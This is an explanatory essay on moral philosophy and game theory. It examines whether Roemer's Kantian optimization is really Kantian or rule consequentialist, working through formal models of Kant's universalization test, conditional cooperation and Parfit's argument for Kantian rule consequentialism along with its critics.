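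Equal gains also require a way to compare payoffs between people. Doubling the numbers that represent the richer player's payoffs would leave her preferences unchanged but raise the poorer player's payoff from 1.625 to about 1.67. Grillo can avoid this by having the players agree on a target and call strategies alike when they divide the gains in the same proportions as the target does. But with the right target, players can reach any efficient outcome that makes everyone better off than in the Nash equilibrium, so they must settle who gets what before they universalize anything.

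Moving the zero point of a scale gives just as much freedom. In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, Sloev and Lianos prove that in a broad class of social dilemmas, any efficient outcome in which everyone's action is above zero can be made a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium by choosing suitable zero points. Grillo's equal division becomes such an equilibrium if the players scale the poorer player's whole payment but only the part of the richer player's payment above about 1.54. Someone would choose 1.54 only if they already knew they wanted that outcome.

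Some zero points have a better rationale. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* considers Kantians who scale only what people contribute beyond the Nash level, on the view that cooperation begins there. Suppose each of two players gets the total contributed minus half the square of her own contribution. Two Nash optimizers contribute 1 each and get 1.5, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and get 2. A Kantian who scales whole contributions and meets a Nash optimizer contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the Nash optimizer gets 2.12. If she scales only the excess over 1, the Nash optimizer's excess is zero, and scaling leaves it at zero. She then does best to contribute 1 as well, and both get 1.5, so the way contributions are described can also determine whether a Kantian gets exploited.

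Salonia proposes equal sacrifice instead. Each player starts from her favorite outcome and works out how much she would give up by changing her own action. Players act in the same way when they give up the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, a player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, which gets her 3. If she cooperates too, she gets 2, so she gives up 1. If both players give up 1, both cooperate.

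This definition doesn't depend on what anyone calls the actions, and in symmetric games it leads to choices that a simple Kantian optimizer would also make. But it doesn't guarantee efficiency. In a battle of the sexes, for example, suppose each partner gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite event, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they spend the evening apart. The best equal sacrifice is 1, so each goes to their own favourite event half the time. Each then expects 0.75, less than the 1 they would get by meeting at the other's favourite.

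Grillo objects that Salonia works out each player's sacrifice separately, so when both players make their sacrifices, the outcome may be unequal and may not be good for both. Salonia admits that he has to compare utility between people but argues that universalization always involves some comparison between people. For example, scaling everyone's hours by 10 per cent assumes that one person's hours are comparable with another's.

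### Who fixes the description

A utilitarian doesn't need a theory of when Grillo's players act in the same way. She can write a single rule that tells the richer person to pay one amount and the poorer person another, and then compare total payoffs. Every rule that raises 2 gives a total payoff of 4, so she is indifferent between payoffs of 1 and 3, 1.625 and 2.375, or 2 and 2. A prioritarian would choose 2 and 2.

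Kantian optimizers would misuse this freedom. The poorer player would write a rule under which she pays nothing and the richer player pays her whole income of 3, giving the poorer player a payoff of 3. The richer player would write a rule under which each pays 1, which would take everything the poorer player has and give the richer player a payoff of 4. Roemer's optimizer considers only her own payoff, so only the requirement that everyone act alike stops her from writing the rule in her own favour. The borrower who dreamt of a heron needs a similar restraint.

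Grillo calls his principle "welfarist" because only payoffs determine whether strategies count as alike. Kant's test depends instead on what a person is doing and why. Grillo's principle isn't fully rule consequentialist either, since neither utilitarians nor prioritarians have a reason to single out equal gains. It is closer to a social contract than to impartial concern for welfare. Grillo treats cooperation as a bargain in which both players can fall back on the Nash outcome, and the richer player stays ahead because her fallback is better.

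Choosing a description of the action because it is efficient is closer to rule consequentialism. Suppose a fishing village shares its catch in proportion to hours worked, and so teaches people to think about changing everyone's hours by the same percentage, because this leads to an efficient outcome. The village is choosing a habit of thought for its results, much as Hooker chooses a moral code. But efficiency is a weaker aim than the greatest welfare, and each villager may still think only of her own catch. If evolution favoured the habit, as Roemer suggests, that would explain why people have it, but it would not show that anyone chose it for its results.

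Suppose a fisher considers what would happen if everyone changed their work by the same percentage, because she believes that working a tenth more is equally demanding for everyone. She would keep thinking this way if the village began to share fish equally, although the result would no longer be efficient. Her own reason determines how her action is described, as a Kantian requires of a maxim, and we could check that the reason is real by seeing whether she keeps to it when the sharing changes. But her next step is not Kantian, because she then chooses the percentage that benefits her most.

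Her sincerity also helps her less than it would help Kant's agent, who can test his maxim alone, because Roemer's players need to share a description of what counts as acting in the same way. If Grillo's poorer player sincerely believes that people should keep equal amounts, she pays nothing and expects the richer player to pay 2. If the richer player sincerely believes that people should pay equal fractions of their income, she pays 1.5 and expects the poorer player to pay 0.5. If both hold these beliefs, they contribute 1.5 in total, the same as two Nash optimizers would.

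## Defences that start from the formula of universal law

Suppose a villager decides how much to fish by considering what would happen if everyone changed their fishing by the same percentage. She acts on a principle of her own, however her village shares its fish, and Kant's formula can test that principle even if she cares mainly about her own catch. Someone defending Roemer's use of Kant's name can therefore start with her principle. The defender hopes to show that the formula forbids the same behaviour that Kantian optimization avoids, and that it does so without ranking outcomes.

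### Defeated purposes

The defence has three premises:

1. A maxim includes the purpose for which a person acts.
2. If everyone defects in a social dilemma, nobody achieves the purpose for which they defected.
3. Nobody can consistently act for a purpose and also will a law that would defeat it.

Therefore nobody can will defection as a universal law, and Kant's formula forbids it.

This applies Korsgaard's idea of practical contradiction to games. If the argument worked for every social dilemma, comparing outcomes would only be a shortcut economists use to find which maxims contradict themselves.

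It does work against people who defect in order to exploit others. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, a player who defects to get 3 needs a partner who cooperates. If both defect, she gets 1, so universal defection defeats her purpose. Someone who evades taxes to enjoy roads that other people pay for is in the same position, because if everyone evaded taxes there would be no roads.

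But a player may also defect because she is afraid of getting 0. If both players defect, each gets 1, so she avoids the 0 she feared. The second premise is false in her case, so the formula permits her to defect. The premise is also false for the player on Roemer's lake who puts in 8 tokens because that is her best reply.

The defender can point out that the fearful player would still prefer that both cooperate, since she would get 2. That is true, but it leads to a prohibition only if we add the premise that a person cannot will a law if she would prefer a different one. This premise is far too strong. On the lake, each player gains 40 cents if everyone puts in 4 tokens and 40.5 cents if everyone puts in 4.5. The premise would make it wrong to put in 4 tokens because of a difference of half a cent. In the dilemma where the best policy is to cooperate 64 per cent of the time, it would make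 it wrong to cooperate always. It would also eliminate Kant's wide duties, because a person could no longer choose whom to help and when. She would have to find the one policy of helping that she would most like everyone to follow.

The premise also gives people with different interests opposite duties. Suppose A, who gains most from the common project, prefers that both contribute, and B prefers that neither does. A could not will universal refusal and B could not will universal contribution, so the formula would forbid A from refusing and B from contributing. The formula then amounts to Kantian optimization, and a defender who relies on the premise has assumed what she set out to prove.

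She could instead include maximizing in the purpose. Suppose a player puts in 4 tokens to get the highest gain that any common contribution could bring her. If everyone did the same, she would gain 40 cents, but the highest possible gain is 40.5, so her maxim fails. Only a contribution of 4.5 tokens would achieve that purpose. This approach requires no dubious premise, but the ranking now comes from what the player wants. Someone who wants at least 30 cents may put in 3 tokens, since everyone would gain 36 cents if all did so, and nothing in Kant's formula requires her to want more.

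A related difficulty is how much guidance the formula can give. In a game with only two actions, forbidding one makes the other a duty, but on the lake, forbidding 20.25 tokens still leaves a wide range of smaller amounts. Some critics hold that the formula cannot yield any positive duties, even the duty to help others. Guus Duindam tried to answer them by deriving duties of benevolence and self-perfection from it. Kahn replies in *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties from Kant's Formula* that the argument for benevolence is ambiguous and faces a fatal objection on either reading. If Kahn is right, the two procedures differ greatly, because Roemer's rule always specifies an action.

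### A formal model of the test

Since so much depends on the player's purpose, it helps to have a model that records purposes separately from actions. Van Hees and Braham (2015) published one, after setting out its definitions in a talk three years earlier. Philosophers had criticised Kant's formula for decades (Allen Wood called it "radically defective"), but van Hees and Braham thought nobody had examined its formal structure systematically.

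The model starts with a set of possible worlds. In each world the players face a game, which specifies their available actions and the outcome of every combination of actions. Some combinations may be impossible, so D denotes the set of combinations that the players can carry out. A person's maxim gives a set T of intended actions and a set A of intended outcomes for each world, so it can prescribe different actions in different circumstances.

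To imagine universal adoption, one has to know what the same maxim would be for somebody else. The model assumes a relation of similarity that matches each person's maxim with a counterpart for every other player. It doesn't explain where this relation comes from, so the difficulties about describing actions remain. Let M be the set of combinations in which all players act on their counterparts:

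M = T₁ × … × Tₙ.

A maxim fails the test for contradiction in conception if, in some world, D and M have no combination in common. Suppose two passengers both intend to take the only free seat on a bus. They can't both sit in it, so the only combination in M is not in D, and the maxim fails.

A maxim that survives can still fail the test for contradiction in the will if, in some world, no combination in both D and M produces an outcome in A. In that world, the person cannot get what she intended, however everyone acts on the maxim. Korsgaard treats this kind of defeated purpose as a contradiction in conception, so the same maxim can fail different tests in the two accounts.

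Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the model gives these verdicts:

| Intended action | Intended payoff | Payoff if both adopt the maxim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 3 | 1 | Fails |
| Defect | At least 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Cooperate | At least 2 | 2 | Passes |

The fearful defector's success follows from a general result. A maxim is completely enforceable if the person's own action guarantees the outcome she intends, whatever anyone else does. The fearful defector's maxim meets this condition because defecting guarantees her at least 1. Braham and van Hees prove that if everyone can act on a completely enforceable maxim together, it never leads to a contradiction in the will. If nothing others do can stop her from getting what she intends, then their adopting her maxim can't stop her either. Their examples include the Stoic who retreats into wanting only what is in his own power,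 and Henry Sidgwick's strong man, who expects to do better in a world where nobody helps anyone.

They also prove that utilitarianism passes the test, which requires only that universal adoption of a maxim *could* achieve its purpose. Suppose all players aim at the same outcomes, and each is willing to take any action that belongs to some combination leading to one of them. Take one such combination. Every player is willing to do their part in it, so it belongs to M, and at least one way of acting on the maxim succeeds. The two people whose phone call was cut off would pass, for example, if each were willing either to call or to wait, even though they might both call.

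Ethical egoism also passes the test. Suppose each player intends to take an equilibrium action and get an equilibrium outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means defecting and expecting a payoff of 1. If both players do this, both get 1, as they intended. So a Nash optimizer passes the test unless she unrealistically hopes for 3.

These results weaken the defence more than the critics' objections do. The defence was that Kantian optimization is Kantian because the formula permits what it recommends. But this version of the test also permits a utilitarian maxim and an egoistic one, so passing it can't show which kind of theory a person holds.

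In response, Braham and van Hees consider whether their version of the test is too weak, whether the egoist and the utilitarian fail the test for contradiction in conception after all, or whether one has to accept that the contradiction in the will rules out less than Kant thought. Van Hees and Braham suggest "comprehensive Kantianism", which tests a person's whole system of maxims instead of each one separately. Suppose the fearful defector also plans to buy something that costs 2, and has no money besides her payoff. Buying it is permissible, and her maxim of defecting passes by itself. But if everyone had both maxims, each would have only 1 to spend and could not buy it. This test would rule out defecting out of caution while counting on the benefits of cooperation, but an egoist who planned to spend only what she expected to get would still pass.

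### Giving Roemer's players maxims

Braham and van Hees's complaint in "Kantian Kantian Optimization", which Roemer accepted, implies that the players should universalize their maxims instead of their actions. The earlier model helps show how much this would change.

In a symmetric game, it makes very little difference whether a fisher imagines everyone taking her action or everyone adopting her maxim. Suppose her maxim is to choose the action that would be best for her if everyone took it. If all the other fishers adopt that maxim too, they will choose the same action, and she will get the outcome she imagined.

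The result is different with A and B. A contributes because she would get 3.5 if both did. Suppose she intends to get that 3.5, and B adopts the same maxim. B then asks what would be best for B if both did it, and refuses to contribute. A contributes alone and gets 0.5, so universal adoption defeats her purpose. She imagined B contributing when she universalized her *action*, but universalizing her *maxim* requires her to imagine B reasoning as she does. Her maxim could pass the test if she aimed only to do better than 0, but then she couldn't cite the 3.5 as her reason for acting.

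Grillo makes a similar demand in his own theory, requiring that the players reach the outcome each of them envisaged. His two players, with incomes of 1 and 3, violate this requirement if each pays the amount she would like both to pay. The poorer pays 0.5 and the richer 1.5. The richer player imagined a payoff of 4.5 but gets 3, because the poorer did not pay 1.5 and, with an income of 1, could not have. If each instead pays the fraction of her income that she would like both to pay, both get the payoff they imagined. That maxim therefore meets the requirement, even though it leaves the poorer player worse off than she would be among Nash optimizers.

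Universalizing maxims would therefore bring Roemer closer to Kant, but it would limit his theory to players whose interests coincide or who already agree on what counts as doing the same thing. The players would also still be choosing the maxim they liked best, which is why critics gave the theory another label.

### Cooperating because it is right

A different defence is that many of Roemer's cooperators, like Kant's honest shopkeeper, act as they do because they think it is right. Roemer grants that strikers may need to punish strikebreakers, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that most strikers fear punishment. The threats may be there to control a few Nash optimizers.

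This motive affects what people do. A player who has it cooperates even when she could safely exploit her partner, whereas the prudent shopkeeper would overcharge a child if he could do so unnoticed.

It is harder to say what she believes to be right. Her reason for following the procedure may be moral, but in following it she compares only her own payoffs. That alone doesn't disqualify her, since the man in Kant's example who refuses to help others also has to think about his own future needs. But when the players' interests diverge, B could refuse to contribute from a sincere sense of duty. She would refuse because she would like both players to do so, and her sincerity wouldn't make this a Kantian duty.

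Motive does not distinguish Kantians from rule consequentialists either, because people can do their duty for its own sake under almost any account of what their duty is. A citizen in Harsanyi's theory may vote because she thinks it is right to follow the rule that is best for society, and she may still think so when voting is inconvenient and nobody would notice her absence.

### Conditional cooperators

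Roemer's cooperators also need to trust one another. He thinks trust leads to cooperation when people are in solidarity, meaning that they share a purpose or an interest, not that they feel warmly towards each other. He describes each person by a threshold q, the fraction of the community that must cooperate before she will. A Nash optimizer has a threshold of 1 and never cooperates. Elster's true Kantian has a threshold of 0, and Roemer's conditional Kantians fall in between.

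Suppose ten workers are deciding whether to strike. One will strike whatever the others do, the next will join once 10 per cent are out, another once 20 per cent are out, and so on up to 90 per cent. The first worker walks out, the second follows, and soon all ten are on strike. If two Nash optimizers replace the workers with thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent, at most eight can be on strike, so the worker who needs 90 per cent goes back. That leaves seven, so the one who needs 80 per cent goes back too. This continues until only the unconditional striker is still out.

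Roemer points out that a few Nash optimizers can have this effect. The example also suggests why Elster wants a separate word for the last striker. Her cooperation doesn't depend on anyone else's, whereas the others' cooperation depends on hers. Kant's duties are unconditional in this respect, so a borrower must not make a false promise even if the people around him do.

On the other hand, it isn't obvious that Kant would tell the last striker to stay on strike, since she loses her wages and achieves nothing. A Kantian can put a condition into the maxim itself, such as "I will strike when enough others are striking for it to succeed, in order to raise our pay." If everybody adopted this maxim, they might all strike and succeed, or they might all wait for someone else to begin. The maxim passes Van Hees and Braham's test, which requires only that some way of acting on it works. It might fail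 a stricter test because the workers could all end up waiting.

The condition alone therefore doesn't make Roemer's cooperators un-Kantian. The more important difference arises when agents no longer trust each other. Kant's agent would apply the same formula to a new maxim, such as defecting to protect herself from people she has no reason to trust, and on the practical reading that maxim would probably pass. Roemer's agent might also defect, but only after switching from Kantian optimization to Nash optimization.

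### Rational, moral or both

Roemer admitted in 2020 that he had been ambiguous about whether such a person is being rational or moral. His claims elsewhere vary in strength. In a survey of his theory, he says only that Kantian optimization is "not irrational".

Kant thinks that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so he would not have put the alternatives like this. On Korsgaard's reading, the false promiser's wrongdoing consists partly in an irrational relation between his means and his end. A full defence of Roemer's label would have to show that exploiting a trusted partner is irrational in a similar way. The claim that a rational person may cooperate with her is much weaker, and it leaves defection rational as well.

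At one point Roemer comes down firmly on the side of morality, and his argument is revealing. He looks for ways of sharing what people produce that some form of Kantian optimization makes efficient. He finds that in his model economies these are exactly the rules that give person i the share

(Eᵢ + β) / (E₁ + … + Eₙ + nβ),

where Eᵢ is her work and β is zero or any positive number, together with equal division, which the rule approaches as β grows. When β is zero, people share in proportion to work. Two fishers who work 2 and 6 hours would get 25 and 75 per cent of the catch under the proportional rule, 50 per cent each under equal division, and 37.5 and 62.5 per cent if β were 4.

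People have long regarded both proportional and equal sharing as fair. Roemer concludes that his theorem supports the view that Kantian optimization is "the right way of thinking about morality". But he recommends this way of thinking because of the efficient and fair arrangements that go with it, and a rule consequentialist who valued equality could use the theorem in the same way.

Roemer considers only simple Kantian optimization natural. He recommends the multiplicative and additive versions, which he calls "not natural", to people who find their symmetry fair. Natalie Gold notes in her review of *How we cooperate* that his survey data on why people recycle and vote also fit several other theories, so the data don't show that people follow even the simple version.

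### Universalizing a strategy

Some philosophers would say that Kantians should change their view to make room for the conditions that Elster finds suspect. In *Toward Moral Science*, Schmidtz (2024) describes a "strategic deontology", in which people ask which *strategy* they could universalize, rather than which behaviour. (Deontology is the family of moral theories, including Kant's, that put duties before results.) Unconditional cooperation looks universalizable as behaviour, but other players may respond by free-riding. Schmidtz thinks reciprocity is the strategy that can be universalized. He took up the idea in reply to a commentator, Mark Pennington, and says he did not mean to align his own theory with it.

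The point is easiest to see in a repeated game, such as a prisoner's dilemma that two people play ten times. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

| Strategy | Total against the same strategy | Total against constant defection | What the constant defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Reciprocate | 20 | 9 | 12 |

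Reciprocity and unconditional cooperation each bring every player 20 if everyone adopts them. A Kantian optimizer who imagines universal adoption therefore has no reason to prefer reciprocity, and neither does someone who asks whether universal adoption would defeat the strategy's purpose. Reciprocity is better because of what happens when the other player uses a different strategy. Against a reciprocator, a player gets 20 by cooperating and only 12 by always defecting, though if she knows which round is last, she can gain a point by defecting in it. Against an unconditional cooperator, she gets 30 by always defecting.

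Schmidtz is surely right that a morality for people who respond to one another has to take those responses into account. But reciprocity is attractive here because it gives others little reason to depart from it, which is close to the idea of a Nash equilibrium. Roemer wanted to replace explanations that rely on later punishment. He calls them "Ptolemaic", after Ptolemy, whose system of astronomy became ever more complicated because it started from the wrong assumption. So strategic deontology makes conditional cooperation acceptable to a Kantian by bringing back much of what Roemer wanted to leave out.

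Schmidtz describes a "strategic consequentialism" that aims to improve the partner's strategy instead of her payoff, by teaching her that she gains by reciprocating. This theory ends up recommending the same conduct as Kantianism, so the conduct doesn't separate Kantians from consequentialists.

### A family likeness, and the formula of humanity

The most modest defence of the name is that Roemer's cooperator resembles Kant's agent in imagining that everyone does as she does and in refusing to make an exception for herself. Grillo adds that this kind of morality gives people a duty to do their part, which differs from concern for other people's welfare. Istrate, who finds the link with Kant loose, could accept all of this.

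This is a reasonable defence of the label "Kantian", and it fits Roemer's statement that he uses the word for its suggestive meaning. But Grillo observes that universalization appears in many religious and civic codes, often together with the golden rule, and Harsanyi's rule utilitarian universalizes too. Because Kant and Harsanyi share this feature, it can't show that Roemer's optimization is Kantian rather than rule consequentialist.

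Roemer's cooperator looks less like Kant's agent under the formula of humanity, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Nyholm writes in *Kant's universal law formula revisited* that Kantians increasingly prefer this formula because they think only it leads reliably to acceptable conclusions. He thinks they have given up on universal law too soon, partly because of misleading translations. Kant regarded the two formulas as versions of one principle, but *The Will of All in Kant's Groundwork* describes the apparent problem that they differ in meaning and in the cases they cover.

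The formula of humanity explains, without reference to universal adoption, why it is wrong to exploit a partner. The exploiter gets her payoff of 3 only by relying on her partner's cooperation in a way he could not agree to if he knew what she was doing. The formula also gives Grillo's poorer player a complaint that Kantian optimization leaves out. When the richer player gains at her expense, she can ask whether the arrangement treats her as more than a source of contributions.

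The formula doesn't condemn everyone who cooperates for their own benefit. Two people who build a house together, each for their own shelter, use each other's labour, but both have agreed to it and both gain. But Kant holds that treating people as ends also means helping them achieve their purposes, as far as one can. A builder who followed Kant would have to care whether the other person had shelter, whereas Roemer designed his theory to explain cooperation among people who don't care about each other in this way.

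## Whether Kant's formula itself leads to rule consequentialism

People who argue over Roemer's label assume that Kant's moral theory and rule consequentialism are rivals. John Stuart Mill thought Kant's formula made sense only as a test of consequences. If he was right, Kantian optimization can be both Kantian and rule consequentialist.

### Mill's charge and Hare's question

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to show any contradiction in everyone's adopting outrageously immoral rules. According to Mill, Kant shows only that nobody would choose to put up with the consequences. Walschots (2021), in *Kant and Consequentialism in Context*, separates two of Mill's claims. The first is that looking for contradictions can't distinguish moral maxims from immoral ones. The second is a repair Mill considers charitable, that we should follow rules which all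 rational beings could adopt "with benefit to their collective interest". Kant's statement that disadvantages play no part in the test doesn't answer Mill, because Mill thinks the test doesn't work without them.

Gottlob August Tittel had made much the same charge in 1786, a year after the *Groundwork* appeared. Arthur Schopenhauer thought instead that Kant's test tacitly assumed that "I can will only that state in which I am best off". On this account, the man who considers a world without help rejects it because he would like to receive help, not because he wants to give any. Schopenhauer meant this as a criticism, but the man he describes is very close to Roemer's optimizer. If A and B both contribute to the common project, they gain 3 together but B loses 0.5, so Mill's version of Kant would have B contribute, while Schopenhauer's would let her refuse.

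Walschots argues that Kant knew of Tittel's book and of a similar complaint by the reviewer H. A. Pistorius, and answered both indirectly in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. Kant thought the moral law has to come first and settle what counts as good, so he rejected the consequentialist method of first deciding what is good and then working out which acts are right.

In "Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?", the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that Kant was not a utilitarian but could have been one, and that Kant's formal theory perhaps even required it. Kant says that if other people are ends in themselves, their ends must as far as possible be my ends too. Hare reasoned that anyone who takes on everybody's ends must weigh them against one another, as a utilitarian does. He called this position "rational-will" utilitarianism because it aims to satisfy what people rationally will.

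David Cummiskey argued along similar lines in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996). Kant counts other people's happiness among the ends that every rational agent must have, and Cummiskey asks why we shouldn't promote it as effectively as possible. Kant answers that strict duties limit how we may promote it, but Cummiskey thinks Kantians have to prove this rather than assume it. In "Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism" (2011), he adds that a consequentialist principle passes even Korsgaard's practical version of the test, because if everyone tried to promote the good, this would promote it further and defeat nobody's purpose. Shelly Kagan's "Kantianism for Consequentialists" (2002) also defends an argument from Kant's foundations to consequentialism.

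Passing the test proves little, though, because ethical egoism also passes it in Braham and van Hees's model. To show that Kant's formula leads to rule consequentialism, one would have to show that the formula rules out the alternatives.

### Parfit's changes to the formula

In his lectures *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit tried to show that Kant's formula itself leads to rule consequentialism. The lectures became the core of his book *On What Matters* (2011) (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*).

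Parfit agrees with Mill that the test for contradiction in conception is a poor guide to right and wrong. Most liars act on a maxim like "Lie when that would benefit me" rather than "Always lie". If everyone lied when it would benefit them, people would still tell the truth most of the time, because lying seldom benefits the liar, and so some lies would succeed. The test does condemn the false promise, but for a reason that would also condemn admirable acts. Parfit imagines a German civilian during the Second World War who lies to the police to help Jews escape. His lie works because the police expect honest answers. If everyone thought such lies permissible, the police would stop believing them, and his lie would fail for the same reason the false promise does.

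Parfit therefore relies on the other half of Kant's test, which is about what a person could rationally will. He thinks this works best when many people can act in the same way, their acts have similar effects, and the burdens fall fairly evenly. In one of his examples, overfishing, one boat's extra catch does almost no harm to each of the other fishers, so ordinary principles against harming people tend not to rule it out. Yet no fisher could rationally will that everyone overfish. Overfishing, which is Roemer's favourite case, is thus also one of the cases that most strongly support Kant's formula.

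In other cases the formula faces two objections, and Parfit changes its wording to answer each. One is what he calls the mixed maxims objection. An egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever is best for himself saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. He couldn't will that everyone be an egoist, because other people's egoism would hurt him, so Kant's formula implies that he acts wrongly in saving the child. Parfit thinks this is absurd, and would apply the test to what the man is intentionally doing rather than to his general policy. This brings Parfit nearer to Roemer, whose theory Braham and van Hees criticized for universalizing actions instead of maxims.

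The impartiality objection concerns people who do to others what nobody will do to them. Parfit's example is a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away Black guests. The other hotel owners around him do the same, and he could happily will that they continue, so he passes Kant's test. Under Kant's formula he asks "What if everyone did that?" when he ought to ask "What if they did that to me?" Rich people who give nothing to the poor can pass the test in the same way.

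To remedy this, Thomas Nagel, like Hare, would have us imagine being in everyone's position. If B imagined living A's life as well as her own, she would weigh A's gain of 3.5 against her own loss of 0.5 and contribute. John Rawls objected that this treats separate lives as one, although A's gain does not compensate B for her loss. He preferred a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are. Parfit replies that the veil hides conflicts between people instead of resolving them. Someone behind it might gamble on a principle that turned out to place a terrible burden on her.

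He prefers a proposal by T. M. Scanlon, in which people know who they are and the test is what all of them could will. This leads to what he calls Kantian contractualism, the principle that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. A principle that excluded the hotel owner's guests fails this test because those guests could not rationally will it.

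Parfit also changes which reasons count. When he tests the hotel owner against Kant's wording, he sets aside any reasons the man has to care about other people, because he thinks Kant's formula doesn't assume that we have them. Under the new principle, he includes these reasons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from including them rather than from the word "everyone". If the hotel owner had strong reasons to care about the people he turned away, it would be less clear that he could rationally will segregation even on Kant's own wording.

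### From what everyone could will to the best principles

Parfit calls principles "optimific" if things would go best were everyone to accept them. His argument is short:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. Everyone could rationally will the universal acceptance of the optimific principles.
3. There are no other principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.

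Therefore everyone ought to follow the optimific principles, as rule consequentialists believe.

In Parfit's sense, a person "could rationally will" something if she knows the relevant facts and has sufficient reason to choose it. An outcome is "best" if everyone would have most reason to prefer it from an impartial point of view. The best outcome need not have the most total welfare, since people may have impartial reasons to want benefits shared more equally.

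The claim that everyone could will the optimific principles is surprising, because any set of principles will be bad for somebody. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue who will die young, along with the people she loves, if everyone accepts the optimific principles. But she is choosing for everybody, now and in the future, and under any significantly different principles millions of other people would lose their lives. Parfit assumes only that she has sufficient reason to give a stranger's well-being at least one-millionth of the weight she gives her own. He needs to show only that she could rationally make the sacrifice, not that reason *requires* her to.

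He defends the remaining premise by looking at who loses under the alternatives. If some other set of principles would make things go much worse, it would be much worse for certain people. They would have strong personal reasons against choosing it, and impartial reasons as well. Since they would have no opposing reasons, they couldn't rationally choose it.

The argument supports rules rather than a direct instruction to do whatever is best. Following Henry Sidgwick, Parfit thinks things would probably go worse if everyone accepted that instruction, which casts doubt on Cummiskey's remark that universal consequentialism would further promote the good. The argument also helps rule consequentialists with an old difficulty, which is that if all that matters is how well things go, it is hard to explain why breaking a good rule is wrong when it does more good. Parfit can say that the act is wrong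 because it violates a principle that everyone could will. According to The New York Review of Books, he called his view "Kantian rule consequentialism".

### Sacrifices and the meaning of "best"

Michael Otsuka questions what "best" means in the argument. Suikkanen (2009), in *Introduction*, presents Otsuka's objection as a dilemma. If the best principles are by definition those that everyone has most impartial reason to choose, it is trivial that everyone has most impartial reason to choose them. These principles might even include a ban on killing one person to save five, which opponents of consequentialism have always wanted. If the best principles are instead those that produce most of something worth promoting, such as well-being, they may require us to sacrifice a few people for the sake of many. Otsuka (2009) argues in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism* that people may have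 decisive reasons to choose principles that forbid such harm.

Parfit would reply that we mustn't appeal to the wrongness of killing when deciding which principles people could choose, since the principles are supposed to tell us what is wrong. Otsuka thinks we may draw on our moral beliefs here, as long as wrongness itself isn't the reason for choosing a principle.

Otsuka's dilemma casts more doubt on whether Parfit's conclusion should be called "rule consequentialism" than on his argument for it. Even if "best" has the wider meaning, Parfit still has to show that Blue's personal reasons don't outweigh her impartial ones, which is not trivial. But a "rule consequentialism" that can contain almost any prohibition is a much weaker rival to Kant than the view Mill had in mind.

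Michael Ridge raises the problem that which principles are best may depend on how many people accept them. The draft of Parfit's book that he discusses defines the optimific principles as those that would make things go best whatever number of people accepted them, but there may be no such principles. Suppose one principle is worth 10 if everyone accepts it and −5 if half do, while another is worth 8 and 4. The first is better if everyone accepts it, but the second is better if only half do. Ridge would choose by the average over all levels of acceptance. With only these two levels, the averages are 2.5 and 6, so he would choose the second principle. He then doubts that everyone could rationally will the principles chosen in this way. An economist might set out such cases as games, and Marginal Revolution's *On What Matters, vol. I, review of Derek Parfit* (2011) expresses frustration that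 Parfit did not.

### Other principles that everyone could will

Jacob Ross disputes the claim that only the optimific principles pass. Suikkanen reports three of his objections. The first is that several sets of principles might be equally good impartially, and different people might have most reason to accept different ones. Grillo's players with unequal incomes are an example. A utilitarian is indifferent between many ways of dividing the cost of their fund, but each player prefers the division that costs her least.

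Parfit partly answers this for goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to. He argues that if the total benefit is the same however people divide these goods, everyone could will equal shares and nobody could rationally will a principle that gave them less than an equal share. This doesn't obviously settle the dispute between Grillo's players, because the richer one can claim her income is already hers.

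Ross also describes principles that are impartially worse, for example because they fail to protect biodiversity, but that make no person worse off. No one would then have the combination of personal and impartial reasons that Parfit relies on.

His last objection concerns distant generations. Suppose the optimific principles require us to give up a great deal so that people in the far future can live well. We could instead adopt principles that let us keep more for ourselves and our families. This would change who met whom and which children they had, so different people would eventually exist. Those people couldn't complain that our principles had made them worse off, since they would never have been born under the optimific principles. Our choice would therefore benefit us without making anyone who ever lived worse off.

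This is a serious problem for Parfit because he gives personal reasons great weight. He leaves open that Blue could rationally choose what is best for her and those she loves, even if this did terrible harm to millions of strangers. If so, people alive now could presumably also rationally choose what is best for them when this makes no particular person worse off. He could argue that impartial reasons are decisive in such cases, but he would need a stronger claim than the one he used to defend Blue's sacrifice.

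### Whether the revised formula is still Kant's

Even if the optimific principles are the only ones that everyone could will, someone might deny that we ought to follow them for that reason. Gideon Rosen imagines a demon who will punish everyone if they all accept some valid moral principle. Nobody could then rationally will its universal acceptance, so Kantian contractualism would imply that following it is wrong. In *Might kantian contractualism be the supreme principle of morality?* (2009), he concludes that repairing Kantian contractualism to handle such cases makes it too complex and ad hoc to be supreme. Rosen also thinks that acts are wrong because of more basic features, such as causing pain.

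Other critics ask whether the principle is Kant's. Scanlon suggested that Kant meant to ask what everyone could will. Parfit disagrees, because Kant states the formula of universal law nearly twenty times without mentioning what everyone could will. Parfit thinks Kant overlooked the difference because Kant assumed that whatever one person could rationally will, everyone else could too.

In "How I Am Not a Kantian", Scanlon later objects to the reasons that Parfit puts into the formula. Kant wanted to derive morality from what rational agency requires, whereas Parfit begins with reasons to care about people's well-being. Barbara Herman makes a related objection in "A Mismatch of Methods", since for Kant the moral quality of an act depends on how the agent wills it. Seiriol Morgan argues that Kant asks whether willing a law creates a contradiction in the will, as when someone who refuses all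 help undermines the freedom he needs to will anything. He concludes in *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* (2009) that no genuinely Kantian theory could lead to consequentialism.

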